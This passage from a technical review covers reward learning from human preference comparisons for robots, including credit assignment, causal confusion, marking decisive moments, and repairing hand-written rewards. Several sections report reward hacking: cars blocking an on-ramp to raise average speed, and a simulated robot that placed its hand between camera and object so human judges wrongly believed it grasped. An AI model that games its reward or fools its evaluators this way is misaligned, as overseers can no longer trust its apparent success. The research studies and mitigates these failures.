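| Rewards in network 2 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −2 |

The pass has the highest weight in network 1 and the lowest in network 2, yet both networks give the clip the same total. A plot of the weights alone would highlight the right part for network 1 and the wrong part for network 2. Multiplying each weight by its reward would avoid this particular error.

Kim and colleagues train the policy on the rewards r alone, without the weights, so every step counts equally again. If the network gives the lift almost no weight, the answers barely constrain the lift's reward, but the policy is still trained to maximise it.

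### Getting the weights from another source

If choices alone determine the weights so loosely, other information might narrow them down. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) used a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what happens next. Theirs is a transformer, whose attention weights show how much it relied on each earlier step to predict the end of the clip. Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps it relied on most are roughly those a person would pay attention to when summing up what happened.

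The method, Hindsight PRIOR, divides the clip's predicted total reward in proportion to this importance. If the total is −4 and the pass gets half of the world model's attention, the pass gets a target reward of −2. A second loss, added to the usual one, pulls the learned rewards towards these targets. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the resulting policies collected on average 20% more reward than policies trained with earlier methods, and on some tasks the method needed only half as many answers to reach an 80% success rate. These answers were generated from hand-coded reward functions rather than given by people.

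Attention weights are never negative, so all the targets within a clip have the same sign. If the robot gives A a positive total because of its slow pass, the fast lift gets a positive target too. The steps that best predict where an arm will go next also may not be the ones that bother someone sitting beside it. For example, the turn towards the table could help predict the rest of the motion without affecting the person.

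Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the weights from a demonstration. They had noticed that a standard reward network gave nearly the same reward to every step of a clip, even when the true reward varied a lot. Their explanation is that the network only has to score the preferred clip somewhat higher in total, which it can do without finding the steps that made the difference.

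Their method, called search-based preference weighting, compares each step of a clip with every step of an expert demonstration and measures the distance d to the closest match. Steps that resemble the demonstration get more weight:

weight of step t = exp(−d_t / τ) / (sum of exp(−d / τ) over all steps in the clip)

The number τ controls how uneven the weights are. When τ is very large, all steps count equally, as in the standard method. Of the five values the researchers tried, 0.7 worked best.

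Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as closing a box and pulling a lever, with one demonstration and 100 or 200 answers per task. With 200 answers, its success rate averaged 69%, compared with 42% for the standard reward network, 39% for Preference Transformer and 56% for the best other method that learned only from preferences. Those methods had no demonstration, so the comparison is not quite even, but other ways of combining a demonstration with comparisons also did worse on most tasks. On three tasks, the team tried sharing out the total as Hindsight PRIOR does, with the same demonstration-based weights. Success rates with 200 answers were 10 to 38 percentage points lower, and the team suspects that the extra loss conflicted with learning from the answers.

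The team repeated the experiment on two tasks with 200 answers from experienced human annotators. The method succeeded 56% of the time at closing a box and 70% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer. They also plotted the learned rewards within clips, which followed the true reward much more closely than the standard network's did. These results test whether the robot learned the tasks, but the researchers did not compare the weights with what the annotators had noticed.

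Similarity to a demonstration is an odd guide to what people notice, because it gives little weight to mistakes. Suppose the demonstration moves at a speed of 1 throughout, and distance is just the difference in speed. With τ = 0.7, the weights in the opening example are:

| | Lift | Pass | Set-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A (3, 1, 3) | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Trajectory B (1, 3, 1) | 49% | 3% | 49% |

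The method picks out the slow pass in A but almost ignores the fast pass in B that the person objected to. The weighted speeds are 1.21 for A and 1.06 for B, so the robot's belief that faster is better drops from 0.88 to 0.54. This improvement comes mostly from making the two trajectories look alike. This bias may do little harm in a task such as closing a box, where the important steps are those that achieve the goal. It matters more when the decisive part is a dangerous moment that no good demonstration would contain.

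### Scoring whole stretches instead

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that robots should avoid relying on the scores of single steps. A comparison constrains only the total score of each clip. A total of −2 over three steps could be made up of 0, −2 and 0, or −1, 0 and −1, and the choice would be equally probable either way. A network therefore learns to rank whole clips, but most methods then use it to score individual actions, which it was not trained to do.

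PAWS learns a score for each step, assuming that people compare regret instead of summed reward, but it uses only the total for a clip. The policy then learns to imitate recorded behaviour, and every action in a clip gets the same weight:

weight of clip ∝ exp(total score of clip / λ)

A smaller λ makes the robot concentrate on fewer of the best clips. Taranovic and colleagues chose λ so that, in effect, about 10% of the clips counted in their robot-arm experiments.

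They compared whole-clip weights with single-step weights, based on the same kind of learned scores, on ten simulated arm tasks. With 500 comparisons, whole-clip weights led to a 78% success rate, while single-step weights led to 63% or 67%, depending on the type of network. With 50 comparisons, the rates were about 51% for whole-clip weights and between 40% and 44% for single-step weights. They also trained a network on clips of 64 steps and used its scores for shorter stretches. The success rate fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with eight. Scores learned this way were therefore least useful at the short timescales where someone would look for a decisive part.

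A more direct test compared the learned policies with the expert policy that had supplied the answers. The researchers ranked the actions within each clip by how likely each policy was to take them, then measured how well the rankings agreed with the expert's, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. Agreement was 0.22 for whole-clip weights and 0.05 for single-step weights. Both figures are low, and on a lever-pulling task the figure for whole-clip weights was −0.26.

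The recorded clips suited PAWS because they came from four policies of different skill, so each clip tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights work less well when a clip mixes good and bad actions, and they expect single-step weights to do better if mistakes occur at random. If the arm had spilled some coffee during the lift in trajectory A and the person had still chosen it for the slow pass, PAWS would teach the robot to copy the spill.

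Ten people from outside the research team also answered 50 questions on each of two tasks, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's answers. On opening a door, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. On pressing a button, the rates were 57% for PAWS and 55% for Preference Transformer. PAWS can therefore learn from people's choices, but it is not designed to identify which moment led to each choice.

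### The peak-end rule

Several of these papers justify unequal weights by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how people judge past experiences. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In the simplest form of the rule, the judgement is the average of how the person felt at those two moments.

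Suppose a person's discomfort in each second of two five-second clips is as follows:

| | Discomfort in each second | Total | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm stays fairly close throughout | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Arm swings past the face once | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 |

Someone who added up their discomfort would choose the second clip, and someone who followed the peak-end rule would choose the first. If people judge robots by the peak-end rule, the most intense moment or the last one probably decides the choice, so a learning algorithm could focus on those moments.

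Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested an idea inspired by the rule. The study used 876 corrections from an earlier experiment in which 120 people watched a real robot arm pick up and place objects and could stop it to correct its path. Wang wanted to know how people's opinion of the robot changed before they stepped in, and compared two hypotheses:

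- **Steady decline.** Each moment seems worse than the one before, until the person intervenes.
- **Peak and drop.** The robot seems to do better and better up to some moment, then worse until the person intervenes.

Either hypothesis turns one correction into many comparisons between moments. If a person stopped the arm after four steps, a steady decline means they preferred step 1 to step 2, step 2 to step 3 and step 3 to step 4. A peak at step 2 reverses only the first comparison. A neural network then learns to give each moment a value that fits the comparisons, based on features such as the arm's distance from its goal and how directly it is moving towards it.

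Nobody observes when the peak occurs, so Wang estimated it with a version of *expectation maximisation*. This standard technique handles a hidden quantity by alternating between estimating it and refitting the model:

1. Guess a peak for each trajectory.
2. Train the network on the comparisons that these peaks imply.
3. Use the network to value every moment, smooth the values, and move each peak to the highest point that a large enough drop follows. A small penalty discourages peaks long before the intervention.
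4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the peaks stop moving, or 20 times at most.

The same technique could estimate the decisive part z in the speed example by alternating between estimating which part decided each choice and refitting the weight on speed. But it can settle on a poor answer if the first guesses are bad.

Steady decline did better than peak and drop on both of Wang's tests. The first test was to infer where the person wanted the arm to go. In the experiments used to choose the models' settings, the error was 0.16 for steady decline and 0.24 for peak and drop, where 0 is a perfect match. The second test was to predict how soon the person would intervene, and the average error was 0.94 seconds for steady decline and 1.11 seconds for peak and drop.

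This is weak evidence against the peak-end rule. The rule describes how people look back on an experience, but these people were deciding in real time whether to stop a robot. The rule's peak can also be the worst moment of an experience, while the peak in Wang's hypothesis is always the best moment. A model that has to estimate the peak can go wrong in more ways, so steady decline may have done better partly because it is simpler. Wang could not observe the values people had in mind and relied on the two indirect tests.

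Another of Wang's results is more relevant to credit assignment. A correction also shows that the person prefers the new path to the one the robot had planned. The error in inferring the goal was 0.70 when the network compared the two paths by their average value, but fell to 0.07 when it compared them at 30 matching points along the way. The point-by-point comparison assumes that the corrected path is better at every one of those points.

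### Do the weights show what people attended to?

A weight can help predict a person's answers even when it falls on something the person didn't notice. Suppose the arm's motor hums loudly during the lift in every trajectory where the arm later passes the person too fast. A network could put all its weight on the lift and predict every answer correctly, even if the person never heard the hum. New answers about similar trajectories would not reveal the error. The network can therefore predict well, and the robot can even behave well in familiar scenes, when the network has identified the wrong part of the trajectory as decisive.

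The studies differ in whose answers they used and in how they checked what the network had learned about single moments.

| Method | Who judged the behaviour | What researchers compared the weights or step-by-step results with |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state rewards | Programs | The true rewards and hidden facts |
| Preference Transformer | The researchers, and programs | Their own impression of example clips |
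| Search-based weighting | Programs, and annotators on two tasks | The true reward in example clips |
| PAWS | Programs, and ten outsiders on two tasks | The expert policy's ranking of actions |
| Peak and drop | 120 people correcting a robot | The task's goal and the time of the correction |

Preference Transformer comes closest to checking the weights against people's judgment, because the researchers who inspected them had also chosen between the trajectories. No row in the table includes a comparison with where viewers looked or which moment they would have named as decisive, although researchers can ask people to mark that moment.

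Checking a method against a program's rewards can mislead, because people and programs often choose differently between the same clips. Kim and colleagues describe a pair in which one four-legged robot is nearer the goal but lying on its back. The program, which scored progress, chose that robot, while the person chose the one still on its feet. A method could recover the program's reward for every step and still miss the fall that decided the person's choice.

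Eye tracking could provide evidence about attention. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019) reports that recording where people looked while demonstrating a simple placement task helped a robot infer their reward function. But people demonstrating a task need to look at the objects they are handling, and they may look elsewhere when they compare two clips. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of what decided a choice, since a person might watch the mug throughout and dislike only the moment when it came near their face.

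Merker and colleagues point out that the usual choice model leaves out attention. Their version gives each feature in each question its own rationality coefficient, so a feature the person is ignoring has little effect on the predicted answer. However, the robot sets these coefficients before it asks, based on which features it expects the person to consider, so they are assumptions about the person rather than measurements. They also describe attention to features, not to moments in the trajectory.

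Changing the trajectory would be a stronger test than plotting the weights. If a network gives most of its weight to the pass, researchers could slow down only the pass in the rejected trajectory and ask the person again. If the person now likes both trajectories equally, or switches to the one they had rejected, the pass mattered. If they still object just as strongly, the pass predicted their earlier answers but did not cause them.

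## Learned rewards that depend on the wrong feature

A robot can correctly identify the part of a trajectory that decided the choice and still learn to reward the wrong feature of it. Suppose the coffee-carrying robot works out that every choice depended on how the arm went past the person. The arm passed slowly and at a distance in all the preferred trajectories, and quickly and close in all the rejected ones. If the robot concludes that only speed matters, it may carry the mug slowly past the person's face, a few centimetres away.

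*Causal confusion* means learning to reward a feature that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. The table gives three reward functions that fit these answers.

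| | Large red box | Small blue box | Large blue box | Small red box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for size | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward for redness | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward for both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three learned rewards predict an 88% chance that the person will pick the large red box over the small blue one, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one could, but a designer who never suspected that colour mattered would have no reason to include that comparison. Hwang and colleagues instead ask people to give a reason for each choice.

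Causal confusion (an error about features) and mistakes in credit assignment (errors about time) can cause each other. In the speed example, the robot attributed the person's choice to the fast lift and set-down instead of the slow pass, and so learned that faster was better. An error about features can also cause an error about time. Suppose the arm tucks in its elbow during the lift whenever it is about to take the wide path. A robot that learns to reward a tucked elbow will treat the lift as the decisive part, although the person only cared about the pass.

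### Rewards that predict answers well and produce bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem, though researchers had reported isolated cases for years before it. The study used three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

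Each task had a known true reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on it, then replaced between 0% and 100% of the expert's actions with random ones to get trajectories of varying quality. A program compared every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 error-free answers. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers to learn a reward, then trained a policy on the learned reward. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward.

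| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward of the first policy | 45 | 277 | 17 |
| Learned reward of the second policy | 3 | 124 | 10 |

The last two rows show that the successful policy scored lower on the learned reward in all three tasks, so the learned reward itself favoured the worse behaviour. If reinforcement learning had simply failed to find good behaviour, the successful policy would have scored higher.

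The Reacher arm folded up and spun. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth and sometimes on behind their head. Nearly all the training trajectories had approached the mouth from the front, and the network had learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction instead of reducing its distance from the mouth. A simplified version shows why the answers did not reveal the mistake:

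| Position of the spoon | True reward (minus the distance) | Learned reward (position along the line) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm past the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards agree on every position in front of the face, so any comparison between such positions supports both.

Increasing the number of answers from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. In a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger datasets were enough to learn a roughly correct reward. All the answers in the study came from programs, and the reward networks were small, so its success rates are weak evidence of how often a current system would fail. The study still shows that a learned reward can fail despite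 high accuracy on held-out comparisons.

### What makes the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions, starting with *distractor features*, which are measurements the network receives that have no effect on the true reward. For Reacher, these include the angles and rotation speeds of the joints. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network learned to reward rotation slightly. This barely affected its accuracy on comparisons, but the policy could spin the arm so much faster than in any training trajectory that the reward for rotation outweighed the rest of the learned reward.

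Removing distractors (irrelevant measurements) did not help with the feeding task, because the main mistake involved a relevant feature, the position of the spoon. A designer therefore cannot prevent causal confusion just by removing distractors.

A few wrong answers also did a lot of harm. One simulated person followed the standard choice formula and got fewer than 3% of the questions wrong. The resulting policies did far worse than those trained on perfect answers, even though the learned reward was at least as accurate on the test comparisons. The same was true of a simulated person who skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, possibly because the network then got little information about how to rank bad behaviour. In some cases, a reward with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

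Missing information had the largest effect. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network received data about the food, such as how much had fallen on the floor, and 4% of the time when it did not. Without the data, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot needed the food data only to learn the right reward. A household robot that cannot measure how hot the coffee is could have the same problem learning from a person who objects only to hot mugs near their face.

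In the itch-scratching task, a scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, move a minimum distance from its last point of contact and press gently enough. The network received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine them, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Adding a single feature for whether a scratch had happened sharply improved performance.

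### Why optimisation makes the error worse

Training a policy moves its behaviour towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that nobody compared, where the learned reward may be much too high. Hwang and colleagues use the term "Causal Goodhart" for cases where optimising a feature that only correlates with good behaviour makes the behaviour worse. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

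Tien and colleagues measured this effect with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that is 0 when they are equivalent. They calculated it separately for the behaviour in the training comparisons and the behaviour that appeared during policy training.

| Distance from the true reward | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| On the compared behaviour | 0.233 | 0.210 |
| On the policy's behaviour | 0.598 | 0.707 |

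The larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one where there were answers to learn from, but further from it elsewhere. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on comparisons would probably have picked the worse one.

The researchers tried to fix this by penalising the policy for behaving unlike the compared trajectories. They trained a second network to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. This did not help at any of the four penalty strengths they tried, and the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. They still expected that other penalties might work.

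The other remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, but the evidence on whether this works conflicts. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues collected ten new trajectories from the current policy in each of 50 rounds and added comparisons involving them. The learned reward still predicted answers well and still produced poor behaviour. Earlier, Christiano and colleagues collected answers throughout training on a Reacher task and came close to the performance of the true reward. The studies also differ in clip length, the number of reward networks and other ways, so they don't show why the results conflict. New comparisons can correct a mistake only if the answers contradict it, and a policy can make a mistake in many places that the next few comparisons miss.

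Inspecting the reward function can reveal some errors before a robot acts on them. Tien and colleagues calculated how the learned reward would change if each measurement increased slightly at each moment. In the feeding task, moving the spoon forward kept raising the reward even when the spoon was behind the head, where a correct reward would have started to fall. This check works best when someone knows what the correct pattern looks like.

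### Confusion in recorded data

A robot that has to learn from a fixed set of recordings cannot collect comparisons of new behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this situation, with six small grid worlds that contain misleading clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends with still water, so a reward network may learn to reward still water. The policy can then earn reward by standing still anywhere. In the other three, the clue is the usual position of the goal or the usual colour of a key, which is correct in about 90% of the training scenes.

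IMPEC keeps all the trajectories judged so far in a ranked list. It uses information gain to choose the next trajectory, then places it in the list by binary search, starting with a comparison against a trajectory near the middle. Six reliable answers are enough to place a trajectory among 63 others, and its position shows how it compares with each of them. A rare trajectory that breaks the misleading pattern, such as one that stops the ripples far from the goal, therefore has more influence on the reward.

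On a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, IMPEC's average score was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning and 13.3 for choosing pairs by information gain. Results from individual runs were almost all-or-nothing. The network learned the right goal in some runs and the clue in others, and it learned the clue less often with IMPEC. With only five runs per task, Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Choosing pairs by information gain or volume removal was often no better than standard preference learning. IMPEC also depends on reliable answers, because one mistake can put a trajectory in the wrong half of the list and create many false comparisons.

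### When the viewer relies on the wrong feature

In all these experiments, the answers reflected the true goal, but the network learned to depend on the wrong feature. People can also judge by the wrong feature. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people judging the clips could not tell how far the hand was from the object, so they rewarded this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

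More answers from the same camera would have made the problem worse by reinforcing the trick. Measuring accuracy on held-out answers would not have revealed the problem either, since those answers would contain the same error. For the coffee-carrying arm, a second camera angle would help more than a better learning algorithm, because a single camera facing the person could make a mug that passes ten centimetres from their face look the same as one that passes at half a metre.

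### Repairing a hand-written reward

Comparisons can also correct a reward function that a designer wrote by hand. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill start from the observation that such a reward is often right about most things and badly wrong about a few. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that exploits those few errors to score highly without achieving the designer's goal. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and learns a correction for each step:

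repaired reward = written reward + correction

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between its trajectories and those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It then fits the correction to all the comparisons so far, with two extra terms in the loss. The first term keeps the correction near zero for both trajectories in any pair that the written reward already ranks correctly. The second applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, and keeps the correction near zero for the preferred trajectory, so the method mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one.

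Suppose a designer penalises the coffee arm only for path length, so the direct path scores −1 and the detour −2, but the person chooses the detour. The method could raise the detour's score or lower the direct path's score, and the extra terms favour lowering the direct path's score, for instance by adding −2 to it. These terms may also help with credit assignment. If both paths start with the same lift, penalising the lift would lower the detour's score too, so the loss favours putting the penalty where the paths differ.

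The researchers tested the method on four simulated problems with known reward hacking: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlling self-driving cars near a motorway on-ramp, and watering tomatoes in a grid world. For example, the written reward for the cars was average speed, and the cars learned to block the ramp so that traffic already on the motorway kept moving fast.

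After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to better behaviour than every alternative on three problems and matched the best alternative on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and fitting a correction without the new loss or the reference policy. The method worked about as well with a random reference policy, but it failed in the grid world when the researchers replaced the written reward with a random one. It therefore needs a written reward that is at least partly correct.

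Each round still took many answers, all given by programs. Traffic and tomatoes needed 361 each, insulin 1,521 and the pandemic 6,241. At four seconds per answer, roughly the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a person would need between 24 minutes and seven hours per round. The real time would be longer, because those contractors watched clips of a second or two, while most of these comparisons covered whole trajectories.

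The tomato problem also produced a clear case of causal confusion in a reward learned from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons in which visiting more tomatoes was always better, the network had learned to reward entering any square with a tomato, although the true reward counted only the first visit to each. The policy trained on the learned reward stayed at a single tomato.

Once the new policy beats the reference policy and the written reward also ranks it higher, the repair loss discourages further changes, even if something better exists. On the insulin problem, training a policy for much longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened the patient's outcomes, so the reward still had exploitable errors.

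Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill also suspect that judging whole trajectories caused some of the noise in their results, because it makes credit assignment harder. They used whole trajectories only because simulated answers about short clips are unrealistic, a reason that wouldn't apply if real people answered.

### How long a clip should be

Short clips narrow down where the reason for a choice can lie, and they allow more comparisons in the same viewing time. A minute of viewing covers 15 pairs of two-second clips but only three pairs of ten-second clips. In a shorter clip, unrelated features also have less time to vary along with the one that mattered.

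However, short clips can be harder to judge. Suppose one behaviour is better than another by 0.2 units of reward every second. Under the standard choice formula, a person will pick the better of two two-second clips 60% of the time, and the better of two ten-second clips 88% of the time. Experiments in *S-EPOA* (2024) support the general pattern. When participants picked the clip that better achieved a stated goal, such as running as fast as possible, they made more mistakes as the difference in reward between the clips shrank. Tien and colleagues found that even a few mistakes can damage a learned reward, so clips that are too short could increase causal confusion.

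Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more useful per clip but much less useful per frame. They didn't go below one or two seconds because shorter clips saved people little time. With human answers, their system also failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In simulations of the delivery task by Knox and colleagues, clip length correlated strongly with performance when the simulated people judged by partial return (an average rank correlation of 0.80). When they judged by regret, the correlation was moderate with noisy answers (0.47) and not significant with perfect ones. This fits the idea that length matters most when people ignore what happens after the clip. The simulations don't show how real people cope with long clips, because they don't model people losing track of what they saw.

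The best clip length depends on the task and, as Assmus and colleagues found in simulation, rises with the amount of behaviour people have time to watch. For the coffee arm, a clip that starts just before the pass and ends once the mug is clear of the person would show both the cause of a complaint and its consequence. A fixed length cannot guarantee this, because a spill may take a second to show and a badly placed mug may not fall until someone reaches across the table. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, suggests letting people adjust the length during training, or letting the learning algorithm vary it according to how detailed the answer must be.

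## Asking people to mark the part that mattered

Clips can be shortened only so far. In a human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), 50-step clips were too short for people to judge the behaviour, and the researchers used clips of up to 200 steps. With longer clips, the person can mark the decisive part, so the robot doesn't have to infer it from their choices.

A mark can contain more information than a choice between two trajectories. Marking one of 16 equally likely stretches of a trajectory provides four bits, while a choice provides at most one. How much the robot learns from the mark depends on what the person meant by it and how accurately they placed it.

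### Labelling stretches as good or bad

In *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) asked people online to watch videos of a simulated robot moving through living rooms and bedrooms, and to label stretches of each video as good, neutral or bad. A viewer might label as bad the seconds when the robot passes between a person and the television they are watching. The researchers collected labels for 2,500 videos, most of them shorter than 15 seconds, covering 122 rooms.

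A label of this kind shows when the robot did something wrong, but not what was wrong. A robot that blocks someone's view of the television may also be passing close behind a person at a desk. PlanIt therefore treats the disturbed activity as unknown. For each of six activities, such as watching, working and walking, it learns a map of where a robot would be a nuisance. It fits the maps by expectation maximisation, repeating two steps:

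1. For each point in a bad stretch, estimate the probability that each activity was the reason for the complaint.
2. Redraw each map, giving more weight to the points that probably belong to it.

Suppose watching and working are equally common reasons for complaints, and the current maps give a point a value of 0.6 for watching and 0.2 for working. The algorithm then attributes 75% of a complaint about that point to watching and 25% to working.

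Only the bad stretches go into the maps, but the researchers used all three labels to test the result, scoring each trajectory by its worst stretch. The table shows how often each method ranked a worse trajectory above a better one in rooms not used in training.

| | Bedrooms | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 52% | 48% |
| Hand-written rules for counting interruptions | 30% | 23% |
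| The 2013 system that learned from improved trajectories | 33% | 34% |
| PlanIt, trained on the same kind of room | 32% | 19% |
| PlanIt, trained on the other kind of room | 27% | 17% |

PlanIt's advantage over the hand-written rules is uncertain, especially in bedrooms, because the standard errors are between three and six percentage points. The 2013 system also had fewer rooms to learn from. But the maps looked sensible. For example, people watching television minded a robot that crossed right in front of them more than one that crossed near the screen.

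The robot can also choose which trajectory to show. In a method described by Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, the person cuts a single trajectory into sections and labels each one good or bad. The algorithm then applies the label to every action in the section. It assumes that a good action was the best one available and a bad action was not:

P(good) = exp(α × Q) / (sum of exp(α × Q) over all available actions)

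P(bad) = 1 − P(good)

Here Q is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes the action and then behaves as well as possible, and α plays the same role as the rationality coefficient β. Suppose the coffee-carrying arm can swing wide or go straight, and that the wide swing's Q is 2 higher than the straight path's under the cautious weights and 2 lower under the hasty weights. With α = 1, labelling one wide swing as good raises the belief in the cautious weights from 0.50 to 0.88. If the section contains three such actions, the belief rises above 0.99, because the formula counts each one as separate evidence. This may be overconfident, since the person made only one judgement.

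To choose a trajectory, the robot samples reward functions from its belief and plans the best trajectory for each. It then shows the one whose labels it expects to change the belief most. The robot could instead pick the most informative action at every step, but the resulting trajectory might move back and forth in a way nobody could sensibly judge.

Cui and Niekum tested the method on simulated grid worlds with eight-step trajectories. On average, two cuts were enough to label all eight actions. The method learned much faster than one that showed random trajectories, and slowly caught up with one that asked for demonstrations in uncertain situations. When they counted each cut and each demonstration as one unit of effort, their method beat both. But a program with access to the true reward made all the cuts, so the experiments don't show whether cutting a trajectory is as easy for a person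 as demonstrating an action.

### Adding marks to a comparison

People can also mark the decisive part while answering an ordinary comparison. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, proposed that the person choose a clip and then tick the steps in both clips that mattered for the choice. The reward network trains on three terms:

loss = comparison loss + 0.25 × mark loss + 0.23 × sparsity loss

For each step, the method calculates how much a small change in the state or action would change the predicted reward. The mark loss increases this sensitivity at ticked steps and reduces it elsewhere. The sparsity loss keeps it low overall, because people usually tick only a few steps. The person's choice between the two trajectories, not the tick, determines whether the reward goes up or down.

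Karalus trained three simulated walking and running robots with 700 answers each. With marks, all three earned higher average rewards during training, but the difference was clear only for the hopping robot, and the robots eventually did equally well without marks. A program made the choices and derived the marks from the workings of a policy that had already learned the task, so people might mark different steps.

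Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people explain their choice in words instead. A language model, GPT-4, receives the explanation and a list of features. It identifies which features the person mentioned, whether they were praising or criticising the robot, and whether each feature was high or low. A search then finds the stretch of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest. These highlighted stretches change the loss:

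loss = comparison loss − α₊ × reward in praised stretches + α₋ × reward in criticised stretches

The signs here follow the paper's stated aim, since they are reversed in its printed equations. The numbers α₊ and α₋ set how much the highlights count. Within a stretch, the last step counts fully and earlier steps count progressively less.

Because the person never marks a moment, the search can pick the wrong one. Suppose someone prefers a trajectory and writes, "It kept away from me." In that trajectory, the coffee arm stays 2 metres away during the lift, 0.8 metres during the pass and 1.5 metres during the set-down. The search highlights the lift because the distance is greatest there, but the person was thinking of the pass. The robot may still learn that distance is good, but it also learns to reward anything else that happened during the lift.

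In simulation, PREDILECT learned two tasks faster with 200 answers than ordinary comparisons did with 400. In one of them, a running task, its final reward was 2,378. Highlights alone reached only 635 with 200 answers and 968 with 400, so the comparisons were still important. A program supplied the highlights directly, based on running speed in one task and distance to the target in the other. Both measures are close to what the tasks reward, so the highlights revealed much of the reward function that PREDILECT was supposed to learn.

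Holk and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated Pepper robot that had to reach a star while avoiding three people. Forty participants, recruited online, imagined themselves as the people in the scene, and each compared 20 pairs of videos. Half of them could also explain their choices. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained without them. In a separate run that used only the explanations about safety, the robot tended more strongly to stay away from people. The researchers did not report asking anyone to judge the final behaviour.

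Participants explained 61% of the choices in which they had a preference. The researchers compared GPT-4's interpretations of these explanations with a human labeller's. GPT-4 identified the right feature 86% of the time, but about 12% of the features it reported were ones the participant had not mentioned. It had the most trouble with speed, perhaps because moving fast helps the robot reach its goal while moving slowly feels safer. Newer language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would not stop the search from highlighting the lift instead of the pass.

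### Correcting a stretch by hand

Someone sitting next to a robot arm can also push it away as it approaches. The push shows which stretch of the trajectory they object to and what they would prefer. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) turns such a correction into a comparison between the original and corrected versions of the same stretch, then puts the rewards of the two versions into the standard choice formula.

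Suppose the person pushes the coffee arm outwards during the pass. The reward network gives the original pass a reward of −4 and the corrected pass −5, so it predicts only a 27% chance that the person would prefer their own correction. Training then raises the reward of the corrected pass and lowers that of the original. The lift and the set-down are not in the comparison, so it can't directly raise or lower their rewards.

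The method also generates small, smooth variations of the corrected stretch and trains the network to score them lower than the correction. This provides many more comparisons from a single push, but it assumes that the person moved the arm to the best nearby position. Someone who stopped pushing as soon as the mug was far enough away might have preferred a slightly wider path.

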